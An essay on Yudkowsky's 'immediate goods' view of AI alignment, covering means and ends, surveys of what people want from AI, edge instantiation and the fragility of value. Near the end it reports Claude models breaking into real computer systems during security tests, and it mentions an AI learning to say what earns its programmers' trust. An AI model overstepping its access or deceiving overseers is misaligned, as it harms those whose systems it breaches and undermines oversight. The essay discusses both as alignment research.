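# Immediate goods as a standard of value for AI alignment

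## What the immediate goods view says

The *immediate goods* view judges an advanced AI by whether it delivers a list of things that people readily ask for. It is one answer to the question of what success would look like in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems whose effects people would be glad of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the view without recommending it in *Immediate goods*, a short 2015 encyclopedia entry now on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. He thought it was a very common answer among people new to the question, and most of the entry discusses how much that matters.

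His examples are "a cure for cancer", "letting humans make their own decisions", and "preventing the world from being wiped out by a paperclip maximizer". A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary agent that always takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. In Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, its utility (the score it tries to raise) is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. The agent isn't hostile to people, but it could use the atoms in their bodies. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI whose designers give it some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on an arbitrary one. Many readers instead picture a factory owner who asked for paperclips and got too many. The last example is therefore a wish not to be destroyed by a badly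 made AI, whatever goal it pursues.

For most of the entry, "immediate" only means that a good comes to mind quickly, which is about all that a medical result, a liberty and an averted disaster have in common. Towards the end, Yudkowsky also uses the word for near outcomes as opposed to their distant consequences, a sense that is easy to confuse with the first.

Yudkowsky wrote the entry for Arbital, a website meant as a successor to Wikipedia, on which each page would explain one concept. Alexei Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, recalls that he and Yudkowsky started the project in January 2015 and that MIRI got a private test version only at the end of that year. Yudkowsky qualifies one remark in *Immediate goods* with "as of May 2015", which places it in the project's first months, when he had hardly any readers. Arbital closed in 2017, and LessWrong later took over its public pages,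 including about 250,000 words by Yudkowsky. This history helps explain why the entry is only a few hundred words long, answers no critics and leaves neighbouring pages to define its key terms.

### A standard for results, not an instruction

The most important of those terms is "value". In the entry *Value*, also on LessWrong, Yudkowsky defines it as a variable that stands for whatever the speaker wants, or should want, to see in the final outcome of intelligent life that began on Earth. One person might use it to mean human flourishing and another to mean a cure for cancer.

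Yudkowsky leaves the meaning of "value" open because the debate about ends is unfinished and much of the engineering looks the same however it is settled. Builders would still have to get the AI to identify the things people want, keep its preferences stable while it modifies itself, and leave themselves a way to recover from mistakes. He therefore separates choosing the goals, which he calls the "value selection problem", from getting them into an AI, the "value loading problem", and uses "value" to mean whatever goals are chosen.

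None of this commits him to the idea that everyone has a private truth about what is good. People do talk each other out of positions and then regard the old ones as mistakes. Some positions also can't serve as a shared target. If Alice wants to own the whole world, and would still want to after any amount of thought, Bob and Carol have no reason to join her project.

Someone who calls a list of immediate goods "value" means that the list is the real test of how well the AI did. They have not yet said what the AI's own goals should be, and in both entries Yudkowsky rules out reading "value" as the goal written into the machine. Similarly, a town council may judge a bus route by whether people get to work, while the driver works from a timetable. The driver can keep to the timetable exactly even if the route takes nobody where they need to go.

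Yudkowsky's own example is a genie. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines it as a general AI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. (Bostrom contrasts it with a "sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own.) The genie in the *Value* entry works on a principle called "Do What I Know I Mean". Yudkowsky explains in Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* that such a machine has a psychological model of its user. It could read a mass of online writing, learn how people think, and guess that someone who orders a cure for a cancer wants the patient to be healthier. The user checks the wish before the genie carries it out.

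Suppose the genie does all this flawlessly and the user understood exactly what they were asking for, but the result is terrible because the order was a bad idea. The genie has succeeded by its own rules for following orders but failed by the standard of value. Yudkowsky holds that people have solved the alignment problem only to the extent that running the genie produces good outcomes from the humans' point of view.

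The lowest AI in Yudkowsky's hierarchy has no understanding of human intentions. If told to cure cancer, it may propose plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient, and the user has to veto them one by one. This AI works very differently from the mind-reading genie, but a person who wants cancer cured would judge both by the same results. Someone can therefore hold the immediate goods view and still object to giving a superintelligence the bare goal "cure cancer".

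### Means and ends

Yudkowsky's case against taking the list as final depends on the difference between instrumental goods, which people want for what they lead to, and terminal goods, which they want for their own sake. His example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Read the Sequences) is a trip to buy chocolate. You put your car keys in your pocket so you can drive to the supermarket, and you want to drive there because it sells chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, you take the keys back out, but you still want chocolate, so you order a chocolate pizza. A rough test of whether a good is instrumental or terminal is therefore whether you still want it when you no longer expect it to lead to something else.

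The essay also describes a simple decision rule that makes the distinction exact. An ideal agent gives each action *a* an expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is how good that outcome would be. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Terminal values belong to U. Instrumental values have no separate term, because they come from P, the agent's beliefs about what leads to what. The news on the radio lowered the probability of getting chocolate by driving and left the goodness of chocolate alone. A person can therefore stop wanting an instrumental good on learning a plain fact, with no change in what they care about underneath.

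Using a list of goods to measure value also risks double counting. In a short definition of the two terms on LessWrong, Yudkowsky points out that instrumental values can't be meaningfully added up, since the same value may be counted more than once. If a list contained both "a cure for cancer" and "better health", the AI would get credit twice for helping the same patients.

### The rival views

Immediate goods is one of several views of value that Yudkowsky lists in the *Value* entry. The most demanding is reflective equilibrium, on which value is what people would want if they had more knowledge, more time to think, and better self-awareness and self-control. Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is a version of this view. It holds that a superintelligence should act on what people's wishes would agree on after such improvements.

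The view he calls "standard desires" identifies value with qualities that people already find very desirable, such as truth, happiness, love and achievement. He models it on a list by the American philosopher William Frankena, one of the most comprehensive that anyone has suggested, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. Unlike a list of immediate goods, Frankena's includes only things that people value in themselves, so it has health but not a cure for cancer. It also includes freedom, although Yudkowsky uses freedom as an example of an instrumental good in *Immediate goods*. Which kind of good freedom is depends on why a given person wants it.

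The "simple purpose" view holds that only one thing, X, matters, and that everything else is unimportant, improper to care about, or a means to X. Yudkowsky cites the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed at a Singularity Summit that the only proper goal of any agent is to increase the compression of its sensory information. If that were true, value would be simple enough to specify exactly, which would contradict what Yudkowsky calls complexity of value, the thesis that no short specification captures what people want. In a fuller copy of the *Value* entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky grants that several problems of specification would then disappear, though builders would still have to make the AI care about X and keep caring about it. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer isn't claiming that nothing else matters, and would be appalled if an AI took the cure to be all they wanted.

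Sceptics who hold deflationary moral error theory think there is nothing to words such as "right" and "fair" beyond what particular people want, and that AI programmers, too, are just doing what they want. These sceptics still have preferences, such as not being turned into paperclips. Yudkowsky says that the position mostly ends up at immediate goods in practice. He doesn't explain why, but his reason is presumably that error theorists recognise no moral ideal that could correct their present wants, so when asked what a good outcome would be, they list those wants, which are immediate goods. An error theorist could consistently choose a different standard, such as what a person would want if they knew more, because that is still a fact about the person and doesn't depend on any idea of rightness.

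The placeholder excludes two further positions, because on either of them there would be nothing to align. The first is that every sufficiently powerful mind will come to pursue the same proper end, and the second is that respecting the AI's own desires matters most. Yudkowsky calls the first moral internalism, but a reader commenting under the entry warns that professional philosophers use that term for a quite different thesis, about how moral judgement relates to motivation.

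He uses the word "value" for all the remaining views on the grounds that their technical problems overlap. He particularly stresses that this overlap "arguably" extends to "intuitive desiderata", which seems to be another name for immediate goods. The overlap matters because, if the beginner's answer raised different technical problems from the expert's, a researcher couldn't explain alignment to a beginner without first winning an argument about ethics.

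### Three claims, and one that Yudkowsky does not make

Yudkowsky makes three claims about the view, in this order:

1. A quickly produced list of wants is probably immature. It will often include instrumental goods, and further reflection will probably move the speaker towards the ends that those goods serve.
2. For technical purposes the immaturity makes no difference. Problems such as edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring way to meet a goal to be an extreme case that the speaker never had in mind, arise for the hasty list and for the considered view alike.
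3. The list might still be a reasonable place to stop, if people agree on the goods much more than on the reasons for them, or if it would be wrong for an AI to steer outcomes beyond those goods. As of May 2015 he knew of nobody who had defended the view on either ground.

He doesn't hold these claims with equal confidence. He offers the first as a reason for suspicion, thinks the second "usually" holds, and introduces the third with "arguably". The claims are also fairly independent. Someone who thinks their list is perfectly mature could still accept the second, and an immature list could still be the right standard if one of the conditions in the third holds.

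*Immediate goods* presents health and happiness as the deeper reasons for wanting a cancer cure. These reasons are likely to replace the list of immediate goods, and Yudkowsky does not question them there. Elsewhere, he argues roughly that goods such as health and happiness diverge from what people want on reflection once a powerful AI optimizes hard for them. In the index of Arbital's *AI alignment*, for example, the summary of the page on edge instantiation describes an AI that sets out to make people happy and fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. *Immediate goods* is in a different branch of the index, under *Value*.

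One sentence in the entry does invite the confusion, because it sounds like a story about a runaway machine. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cures cancer in some technical sense without making people healthier, and he thinks the person who asked for the cure would probably not count this as a success. The example doesn't depend on the AI's power. A drug company that shrank tumours without lengthening or improving anyone's life would disappoint the same person for the same reason, which is that they wanted the cure to make people healthier. When Yudkowsky does discuss edge instantiation, he makes nearly the opposite point. It would be as much of a problem for a mature standard as for a hasty one, so it can't be what shows that the hasty one is immature.

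## Why a first list of wants is likely to change

Yudkowsky gives his reason for thinking the immediate goods view immature in a single paragraph. It has four steps:

1. A list of wants that someone produces quickly will often include means to other things.
2. A person who wants something as a means wants it because of the end it serves.
3. If an AI delivers the means without the end, that person will probably not think it has achieved anything of value.
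4. The list is therefore probably not the person's real standard, and further thought will probably lead them to one closer to their ends.

The hedges are his, and they matter most in the conclusion, because the premises are about what a person wants now, while the conclusion is also a prediction that the person will notice the mismatch and change their answer.

### The cancer cure

A drug that destroyed every tumour but left nobody healthier would meet the standard "a cure for cancer" and still disappoint the person who asked for it. The same person would be delighted if an AI kept every tumour small and painless for life, even though it would fail the standard because it hadn't found a cure. In both cases they judge the result by people's health, so the cure looks like a means to health.

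A defender of the list could reply that "a cure for cancer" always meant "a cure that makes people healthier", and that it takes little reflection to add this. That reply deals with the useless drug but not with the painless tumours, where people are healthy without being cured. To count that case as a success, the defender has to drop the cure from the standard and keep the health, which is the change Yudkowsky predicts.

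Other items on a quick list may already be ends in themselves, such as his example of "letting humans make their own decisions". If an AI made everyone's decisions and they ended up healthier and richer as a result, many people would still feel that they had lost something, because they want to decide for themselves at least partly for its own sake.

Heathwood (2014), in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, names freedom as a natural candidate for something good for us in itself, because people tend to want it for its own sake and the desire seems reasonable. Jean Kazez goes further in the same anthology, arguing that autonomy, the ability to choose the principles you live by and act on them, is a basic good that improves a life even if the person living it doesn't value it.

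Heathwood himself rejects views of that kind. He imagines a man, Charlie, who reads in a philosophy journal that freedom makes lives better, so he moves to a state with higher speed limits. Charlie never wants to drive faster, gets nothing else out of the move, and concludes that he is no better off. Heathwood agrees, and holds that something benefits a person only if it is, or leads to, something they want, like or care about. A higher speed limit is a minor freedom, but he thinks he could construct a similar case for any supposedly objective good.

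Even if he is right, Charlie's case counts only against giving freedom to people who are indifferent to it. Someone who wants freedom for its own sake benefits from getting it on Heathwood's theory too, even if it leads to nothing else.

### Is health an end?

In the cancer example, Yudkowsky's next step is "healthier or happier humans". Health and happiness need not both be ends, because philosophers disagree about health. Frankena's list counts it as an end, while Heathwood thinks that bodily health, like medicine, is merely instrumental.

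The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conversation that would reveal this disagreement. Someone asks why it is good to exercise, and you answer that exercise promotes health. If they then ask what is good about health, you can name a further good or say that being healthy is simply a good way to be. The questions have to stop eventually, because goodness that one thing derives from another must start somewhere, but two people can stop at different answers.

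"It just is" can also mean either that health is good for whoever has it or that it makes the world better. You might agree that health is good for a villain and still deny that it makes the world better. An AI that cured everyone would cure the villain too, so anyone using health as the standard would have to decide whether to count his cure as an improvement.

A study question printed after Heathwood's essay suggests testing whether you value health as an end by comparing two cases that are exactly alike except that one person is healthier. For example, two women feel equally well, do the same things and die on the same day, but one has had a tiny, symptomless tumour for forty years. If you think her life went no worse for the tumour, you probably value health for what it leads to, but if you think the other woman was better off, you treat health as an end.

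If Heathwood is right, "health" can fail in the same way as "a cure for cancer", since an AI could give people perfect bodies and leave them with nothing they wanted to do. The cure is a means whether or not Heathwood is right. Yudkowsky can therefore show that the speaker should revise the answer "a cure for cancer" without settling what their final answer should be.

### Finding a purpose is only part of reflection

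Heathwood discusses someone who craves cherry pie without knowing that they have developed a serious allergy to cherries. Because of cases like this, many philosophers think a person's good depends on their "idealized" desires, the ones they would have if they knew all the facts, appreciated them vividly and thought rationally. Heathwood sees no need to idealize, because the person already strongly wants not to suffocate or end up in an emergency room, and these desires outweigh the craving.

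The useless cancer cure is like the pie. The person who asked for it already wants people to be healthy, and the cure doesn't satisfy that want. The example therefore shows a conflict between two things they want today, but it doesn't show whether they would want something else entirely if they were better informed.

Heathwood also doubts that a fully informed version of a person should have the last word on what is good for them. Someone who enjoys peanuts and baseball might, with full information, prefer caviar and experimental music, but he thinks peanuts and baseball are what benefit them now. He also calls it wishful thinking to expect knowledge and clear thinking to rid everyone of pointless or immoral desires. His theory is about what benefits a person, so someone could accept it and still want an AI to answer to people's considered judgement. They would need a further argument for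 that, because the cancer example doesn't supply one.

### What Americans hope AI will do

Whether people's lists do change is partly a question of fact. For the first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 on behalf of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Technological progress and making life easier in general tied at 23%.

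YouGov weighted the answers to match the US population, and the national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain a 12-point lead. Yudkowsky's stock example is evidently popular. But Anthropic supplied the options, and people may recognise a good on a list that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. So we can't tell from this result whether a cure comes to mind first.

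The survey also doesn't show why people want what they chose. About twice as many respondents chose curing diseases as chose making life easier, though an easier life sounds more like an end. Someone who values cures only because they make life easier could still choose cures as the more definite hope.

### What people say a wish is for

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* addresses the question more directly. During one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude.ai users, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and followed up on their answers. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories, except for about 1% who expressed none.

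| Main wish | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence, such as handing over routine work to concentrate on harder problems | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation, including emotional wellbeing and health | 13.7% |
| Life management, such as schedules and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom, for family, friends, hobbies or rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation, including cures for disease | 9.4% |
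| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Cures are much less prominent here than in the survey, probably in part because the questions were worded differently. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant's published transcript, the interviewer asks what they would choose if AI could help "with anything in your life". That invites a personal wish, whereas the survey asked about hopes for AI in general. The survey also let people name three hopes and included Americans who don't use AI. Still, if changing the question can move a cure from the top of the list to near the middle, a quick list is an unreliable standard, even before anyone separates the means from the ends.

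In the interviews, people mentioned Yudkowsky's other two examples mainly as fears. When the interviewer asked how AI might develop against their wishes, 21.9% mentioned the loss of human autonomy and 6.7% mentioned existential risk, which includes AI escaping control or causing extinction. Neither has its own category among the wishes, so a list based only on hopes could easily miss both.

Many people who first wished for productivity turned to life outside work when the interviewer asked what their wish would make possible. For example, a wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. A worker in Colombia recalled that AI had let her cook with her mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less brain power on clients and have time to read more books.

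Anthropic writes that "many" people made this move, but its article doesn't say how many. The 11.1% under time freedom doesn't measure this, because some of those people may have asked for free time straight away, and others may have moved from productivity to something else, such as money.

Even a wish for a cure can be about more than health. A software engineer in Poland hoped that AI would help find a cure for a daughter's neural disorder so that she would have "equal chances in the world", which is a hope for fairness or opportunity.

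### How much the interviewer contributed

Published transcripts show how the interviewer brought out these purposes. The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* first asked for help with research, organising and planning. The interviewer asked what this would "free you up to actually do", and the participant said they wanted to be like the conductor of a symphony, without having to play every instrument. They later said AI should be a collaborator in their work, not a replacement for it. An AI that handed over finished apps would do all the research and planning they had asked for without giving them the collaboration they wanted. The end revealed by the follow-up questions was taking part in making the apps, which is closer to Yudkowsky's "letting humans make their own decisions" than to health. Rereading the transcript three months later, the participant was surprised by how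 little their thinking had changed.

The transcript in *Interview with Claude* (2025) is weaker evidence, because Claude, the interviewer, suggested the deeper goal to the interviewee. A visual-effects artist asked for an AI assistant that would plan ahead without being told to. When Claude asked about "the larger hope" behind this, the artist mostly listed more tasks, such as giving reminders, updating the calendar and buying groceries. Claude then proposed that "the deeper goal" was to free up mental bandwidth for work that mattered, and asked whether that sounded right. The artist said yes, and may well have meant it, then described how hard life with ADHD was.

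In *what the ai*, a third participant wanted help with the technical side of 3D modelling. The interviewer again asked about "the larger hope", and the participant said the help would let them work on indie games more often. The interviewer asked all three what lay behind their first wish, so the shift that Anthropic reports comes partly from the interview script. Hybrid Horizons' newsletter essay *What do you want from AI?* doesn't account for this when it describes eighty thousand people revealing the same underlying condition "unprompted".

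Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, note that Anthropic did not publish the prompts or hypotheses behind its follow-up questions. They also argue that an AI working from fixed instructions can't respond to a person's tone and demeanour as a human interviewer would. Claude is more flexible in the transcripts than this suggests, since its questions respond to what each person has just said. The missing prompts are a harder objection to answer, because outsiders need to know how hard Claude pressed people for a deeper hope, and whether it often suggested one.

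The sample and the sorting are also reasons to doubt the list. In *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic notes that it heard only from holders of personal accounts who chose to respond, and warns that Claude may have misjudged details it inferred from passing remarks, such as people's occupations. Claude could similarly misjudge people's wishes when sorting them. If someone asks for faster work and then talks about their children, Claude has to decide which they "most wanted".

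Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Claude, and its conclusion that most of the visions come down to AI helping people "live better, not simply work faster" could serve as advertising. But the company also publishes unfavorable results. In its survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

Despite these reservations, the interviews support the modest part of Yudkowsky's argument, that some people name a means first and can say what they want it for when asked. The interviews don't show that the new answer is an end, since mental bandwidth and free time are themselves useful mainly for other things. They are also a poor measure of what people would want after full reflection. The interviewer told participants to expect a 10 to 15 minute conversation, and its questions drew out what they already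 thought. Full reflection would also require new facts, opposing arguments and time to reconsider.

Experience can change a person's mind in ways that asking about purposes would miss. One user in South Korea talked more with Claude while a friendship was under strain, because Claude seemed to understand them. They lost the friend and now call what they did "a stupid choice". If an interviewer had asked beforehand what the conversations were for, the user might have said they wanted to be understood. They regret the choice even though, by their own account, they got what they wanted.

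## What a strong optimizer does with a short list

Yudkowsky's second claim in *Immediate goods* is that it makes no difference to the engineering whether a first list is immature. He bases this on problems such as edge instantiation, where the highest-scoring result is a freakish one. A powerful AI could cure cancer in a way that the person who asked for the cure would hate, and it could go wrong in the same way with health or happiness.

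### The highest score is usually at an extreme

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, takes his first example from Bill Hibbard, who once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, a goal they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard meant this to produce happy people. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fill all the space it could ever reach with molecule-sized smiley faces. The AI need not be perverse to do this, because small smiles use less material than large ones, so it can make the most smiles by making them very small.

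The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point more generally, arguing that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. Hibbard's proposal constrained what a smile looks like but not its size. In the same way, an AI that made people as safe as possible would leave them no freedom. Searching for the top score leads an AI to odd readings of "smile" systematically, whereas the word's vagueness alone might produce one only now and then.

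The three goods in Yudkowsky's entry are easy to spoil in this way. An AI could eliminate cancer by eliminating people. One that maximized the number of decisions people make for themselves could keep them choosing between identical items all day, and one that guarded against paperclip maximizers above all else might confiscate every computer. Maximizing "happiness", a more considered answer, leads to the tiny happy objects in Arbital's summary. The person who asked for a cancer cure doesn't need a better theory of value to object to a world without people.

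However, the two standards are equally troublesome only while the AI's goal leaves something out. If builders somehow gave an AI a person's considered standard in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be what that person most wants on reflection, and there would be no edge instantiation. An AI that perfectly pursued the hasty list could still disappoint the person. This difference may be why Yudkowsky says that the standard problems "usually" still apply.

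### Why a "good enough" target may not help

An obvious remedy is to ask the agent for less. Yudkowsky tests this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron and it floods the workplace. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, it scores higher for 4,000 buckets than for four. Forbidding it to move more than 50 kilograms doesn't help, because it can stay within that limit while building other agents to carry the rest.

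The next attempt gives a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less, so extra water doesn't raise the score. But the agent can't be certain the cauldron is full and will stay full. Four buckets might give it a 99.9% chance of success, while a crowd of helpers refilling the cauldron might give it 99.99%. Building the helpers would raise its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999, so it builds them.

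One could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. That permits the four buckets, but also the flood. If any step in the agent's thinking maximizes something else, such as saving disk space, that step may happen to favour the flood. Yudkowsky concludes that "don't try so hard" is difficult to build into every part of a mind. He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. An AI could care about everything people care about, search less hard throughout, or avoid large effects on the world, but in 2016 he knew of no worked-out way to build any of these.

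### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI divides 100 units of resources between health *h* and freedom *f*. The AI is scored on *h* alone, but the true value of an outcome is √(*h* × *f*), so neither good is worth anything without the other. The last column uses √*h* + √*f* as the true value instead.

| Health, freedom | AI's score | Value as √(*h* × *f*) | Value as √*h* + √*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
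| 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 40, 10 | 40 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 90, 10 | 90 | 30 | 12.6 |
| 99, 1 | 99 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100, 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 50, 50 (best split) | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

At first, 80 units are idle. The AI puts them into health, and value triples from 10 to 30. Anyone watching would think the AI was working well. Once the idle units run out, the AI can raise its score only by moving units from freedom to health. The score keeps rising with each move, but value falls to slightly below its starting level at (99, 1) and to zero at (100, 0).

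An AI too weak to reduce freedom would have stopped at (90, 10) and looked like a success. Yudkowsky has the same worry about the smile-maker, which might make people happy until it becomes capable of something stranger. We could then learn little from early tests about what it would do later.

In the last column the AI makes the same choices, but (100, 0) keeps about 71% of the best possible value and is still better than the start. How much people lose therefore depends on how the goods combine as well as on how hard the AI searches. The product suits someone who thinks a healthy life without any freedom is worthless, while something closer to the sum suits someone who thinks it is only a worse life.

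A rule that freedom must never fall below 10 would hold the AI at (90, 10), which scores much better than zero under the product but only 60% of the best possible score. The rule also wouldn't protect a third good, such as friendship, if nobody had thought to include it.

### Why the full list is long

Builders could avoid the problem by scoring the AI on everything that matters. Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Complexity of value* that this would take a great deal of information, and uses Frankena's list to make the idea plausible. The list includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation, and few of its items seem to reduce to the others.

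Yudkowsky thinks freedom can be dropped from the list only if the AI is weak. A weak AI that wanted happiness might provide freedom anyway, because freedom makes people happier and a little more of it may be among the best of the small changes the AI can make. The way for a powerful AI to produce the most happiness is probably to create a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, which have no use for freedom. To show that one good is only a means to another, you would have to show that it remains the best means even when every other method is available.

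Single items on the list are complicated too. Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. When the explainer objects that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

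In his more formal argument, Yudkowsky defines a thing's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Very few 1,000-byte strings have a description even ten bytes shorter, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones, so he thinks we should expect attempts to reduce value to one principle to fail. This argument is weaker than it looks, since human values aren't a random string. Evolution and culture produced them, and a short program might describe that process. Yudkowsky accepts that a fairly simple program might find human values by rerunning whole evolutionary histories. But it would need an absurd amount of computing and would create and discard billions of thinking beings, so he limits his thesis to methods that are practical and ethical.

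It also applies to an AI that must work without further human data once its builders finish it, so it doesn't rule out an AI that learns what people want by studying them.

### Complexity and fragility

Fragility is a separate claim about how much value a mistake can destroy. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, and it creates 0% of the possible value instead of 95%. The missing 50 bytes might include the requirement that somebody be conscious of the happy life.

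Value can be complex or fragile without being both. If a thousand goods each added a little to the total, a description of them would be long, but forgetting fifty might lose only about 5% of the value. The formula √(*h* × *f*) is short, but an AI that leaves out *f* can destroy all value by letting *f* fall to zero. Frankena's list supports the claim that value is complex, but showing that it is fragile requires saying how the items combine.

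Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill take up that question in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They suggest the value of the future may be a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal. Their toy model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible one, reaches about 0.48. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, roughly 7% of the best feasible value.

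A typical future scores low in this model mainly because the five factors are multiplied. If value were their average instead, a typical future would reach about 58% of the best feasible one. The result also depends on drawing the factors at random, because a civilization that got every factor to 0.9 would score 0.59, above the model's "best feasible" future. The model shows how easily value could be lost if nobody were aiming for it, but it doesn't estimate how likely people are to aim for it.

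Moorhouse and MacAskill also mean something milder than Yudkowsky does, since they think a future with a small fraction of the best possible value could still be wonderful in absolute terms. In one of their examples, a hundred billion happy, free people live in peace with nature restored, but their world might treat vast numbers of digital minds as property. This is a difficulty for a list of immediate goods, because an AI could deliver everything on the list, interpreting each item in an ordinary way, and still leave most of the possible value unrealized.

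### Which errors are fatal?

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objects in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) that the standard examples all involve the wrong kind of mistake. In these examples, someone writes down what they value, forgets boredom or consciousness, and gets a repetitive or unconscious universe. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces doesn't make that mistake, and she expects one that learned about human flourishing from examples to get much closer to it than a written definition would.

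She makes the point more precise in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that the familiar examples show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", but are little evidence about small errors. She can't think of a slight error that would be a disaster, and doubts that valuing satisfaction a bit too much relative to joy would be one. People's values also differ, probably even after reflection, so if an AI's values fell within the human range, the future it chose might be no worse for you than one chosen by another person.

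The worked example supports her claim about small errors. Suppose the AI knows that both goods matter but gets the weights slightly wrong, and maximizes *h*^0.6 × *f*^0.4. It chooses (60, 40), which has a true value of about 49 out of a possible 50. The loss is only 2%, even though the AI searches just as hard as before and the true value is still a product that falls to zero if either good does.

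There is a general reason for this. Suppose an AI's estimate of value is never wrong by more than ε for any outcome. At worst, it underrates the best outcome by ε and overrates its own choice by ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best, however hard it searches.

But the error has to be small for every outcome, including those unlike anything in the training data. A program that generates faces only has to produce typical ones. A strong optimizer looks for the outcome with the highest score, and the estimate for that outcome may be badly wrong. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates a neural network, they often get noise and strange patterns. A commenter on Grace's post makes this objection, predicting that any maximizer would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them.

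So whether value is fragile depends on the kind of error and on what the AI does with it. The same flawed estimate might be harmless in an AI that picks ordinary plans but disastrous in one that searches all possible plans. Grace thinks many useful systems could be of the first sort, pursuing a goal in familiar ways without looking for new ones. She adds that if maximizers tend to wreck what their users care about, users have a reason not to buy them.

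Her earlier post also stresses the chance to correct mistakes. Companies, political systems and individuals already pursue aims that differ from everyone else's, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct it faster than its influence grows. She accepts that this reply doesn't help if an AI takes control suddenly.

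### Knowing what people want

In 2023, some people on LessWrong argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made much of the old worry obsolete. When asked whether an outcome was good or bad, GPT-4 usually gave an answer that an ordinary person would accept, and it followed the intention behind instructions. A model like that wouldn't flood a room when told to fill a cauldron. Researchers at MIRI had once presented specifying human values as a large part of the alignment problem, so the critics thought those researchers should now be more optimistic.

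One reply distinguished two meanings of "human values": what people say they value, and what they would value after much more thought. GPT-4 could report the first but hadn't worked out the second, which might require new moral ideas that appear nowhere in its training data. This is the difference between a first list and its mature successor, and it complicates Yudkowsky's claim that the difference is moot. A language model can infer that someone who wants cancer cured doesn't want an empty planet. Whether it could identify what that person would want after long reflection is much harder to check, because nobody knows the answer.

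The other reply was that an AI can know what people want without acting on it. Yudkowsky's supporters said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the hard part was making it care. In his 2016 entry, he had already warned that an AI that gives surprisingly good moral answers may just have learned to say what makes its programmers trust it. The critics accepted the distinction but insisted that specifying values had been a separate problem, and that GPT-4 had made it easier. They seem right about that. Builders can use an AI's ability to say what is wrong with a plan, even if that ability doesn't settle what the AI will do when it makes its own plans.

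### Evidence from current models

Models released since then still show a gap between what they know and how they act, though its size is disputed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human, he thinks it would be close, but he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models.

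Some AI failures already look like mild cases of optimizing for a short list. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake gave them internet access. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

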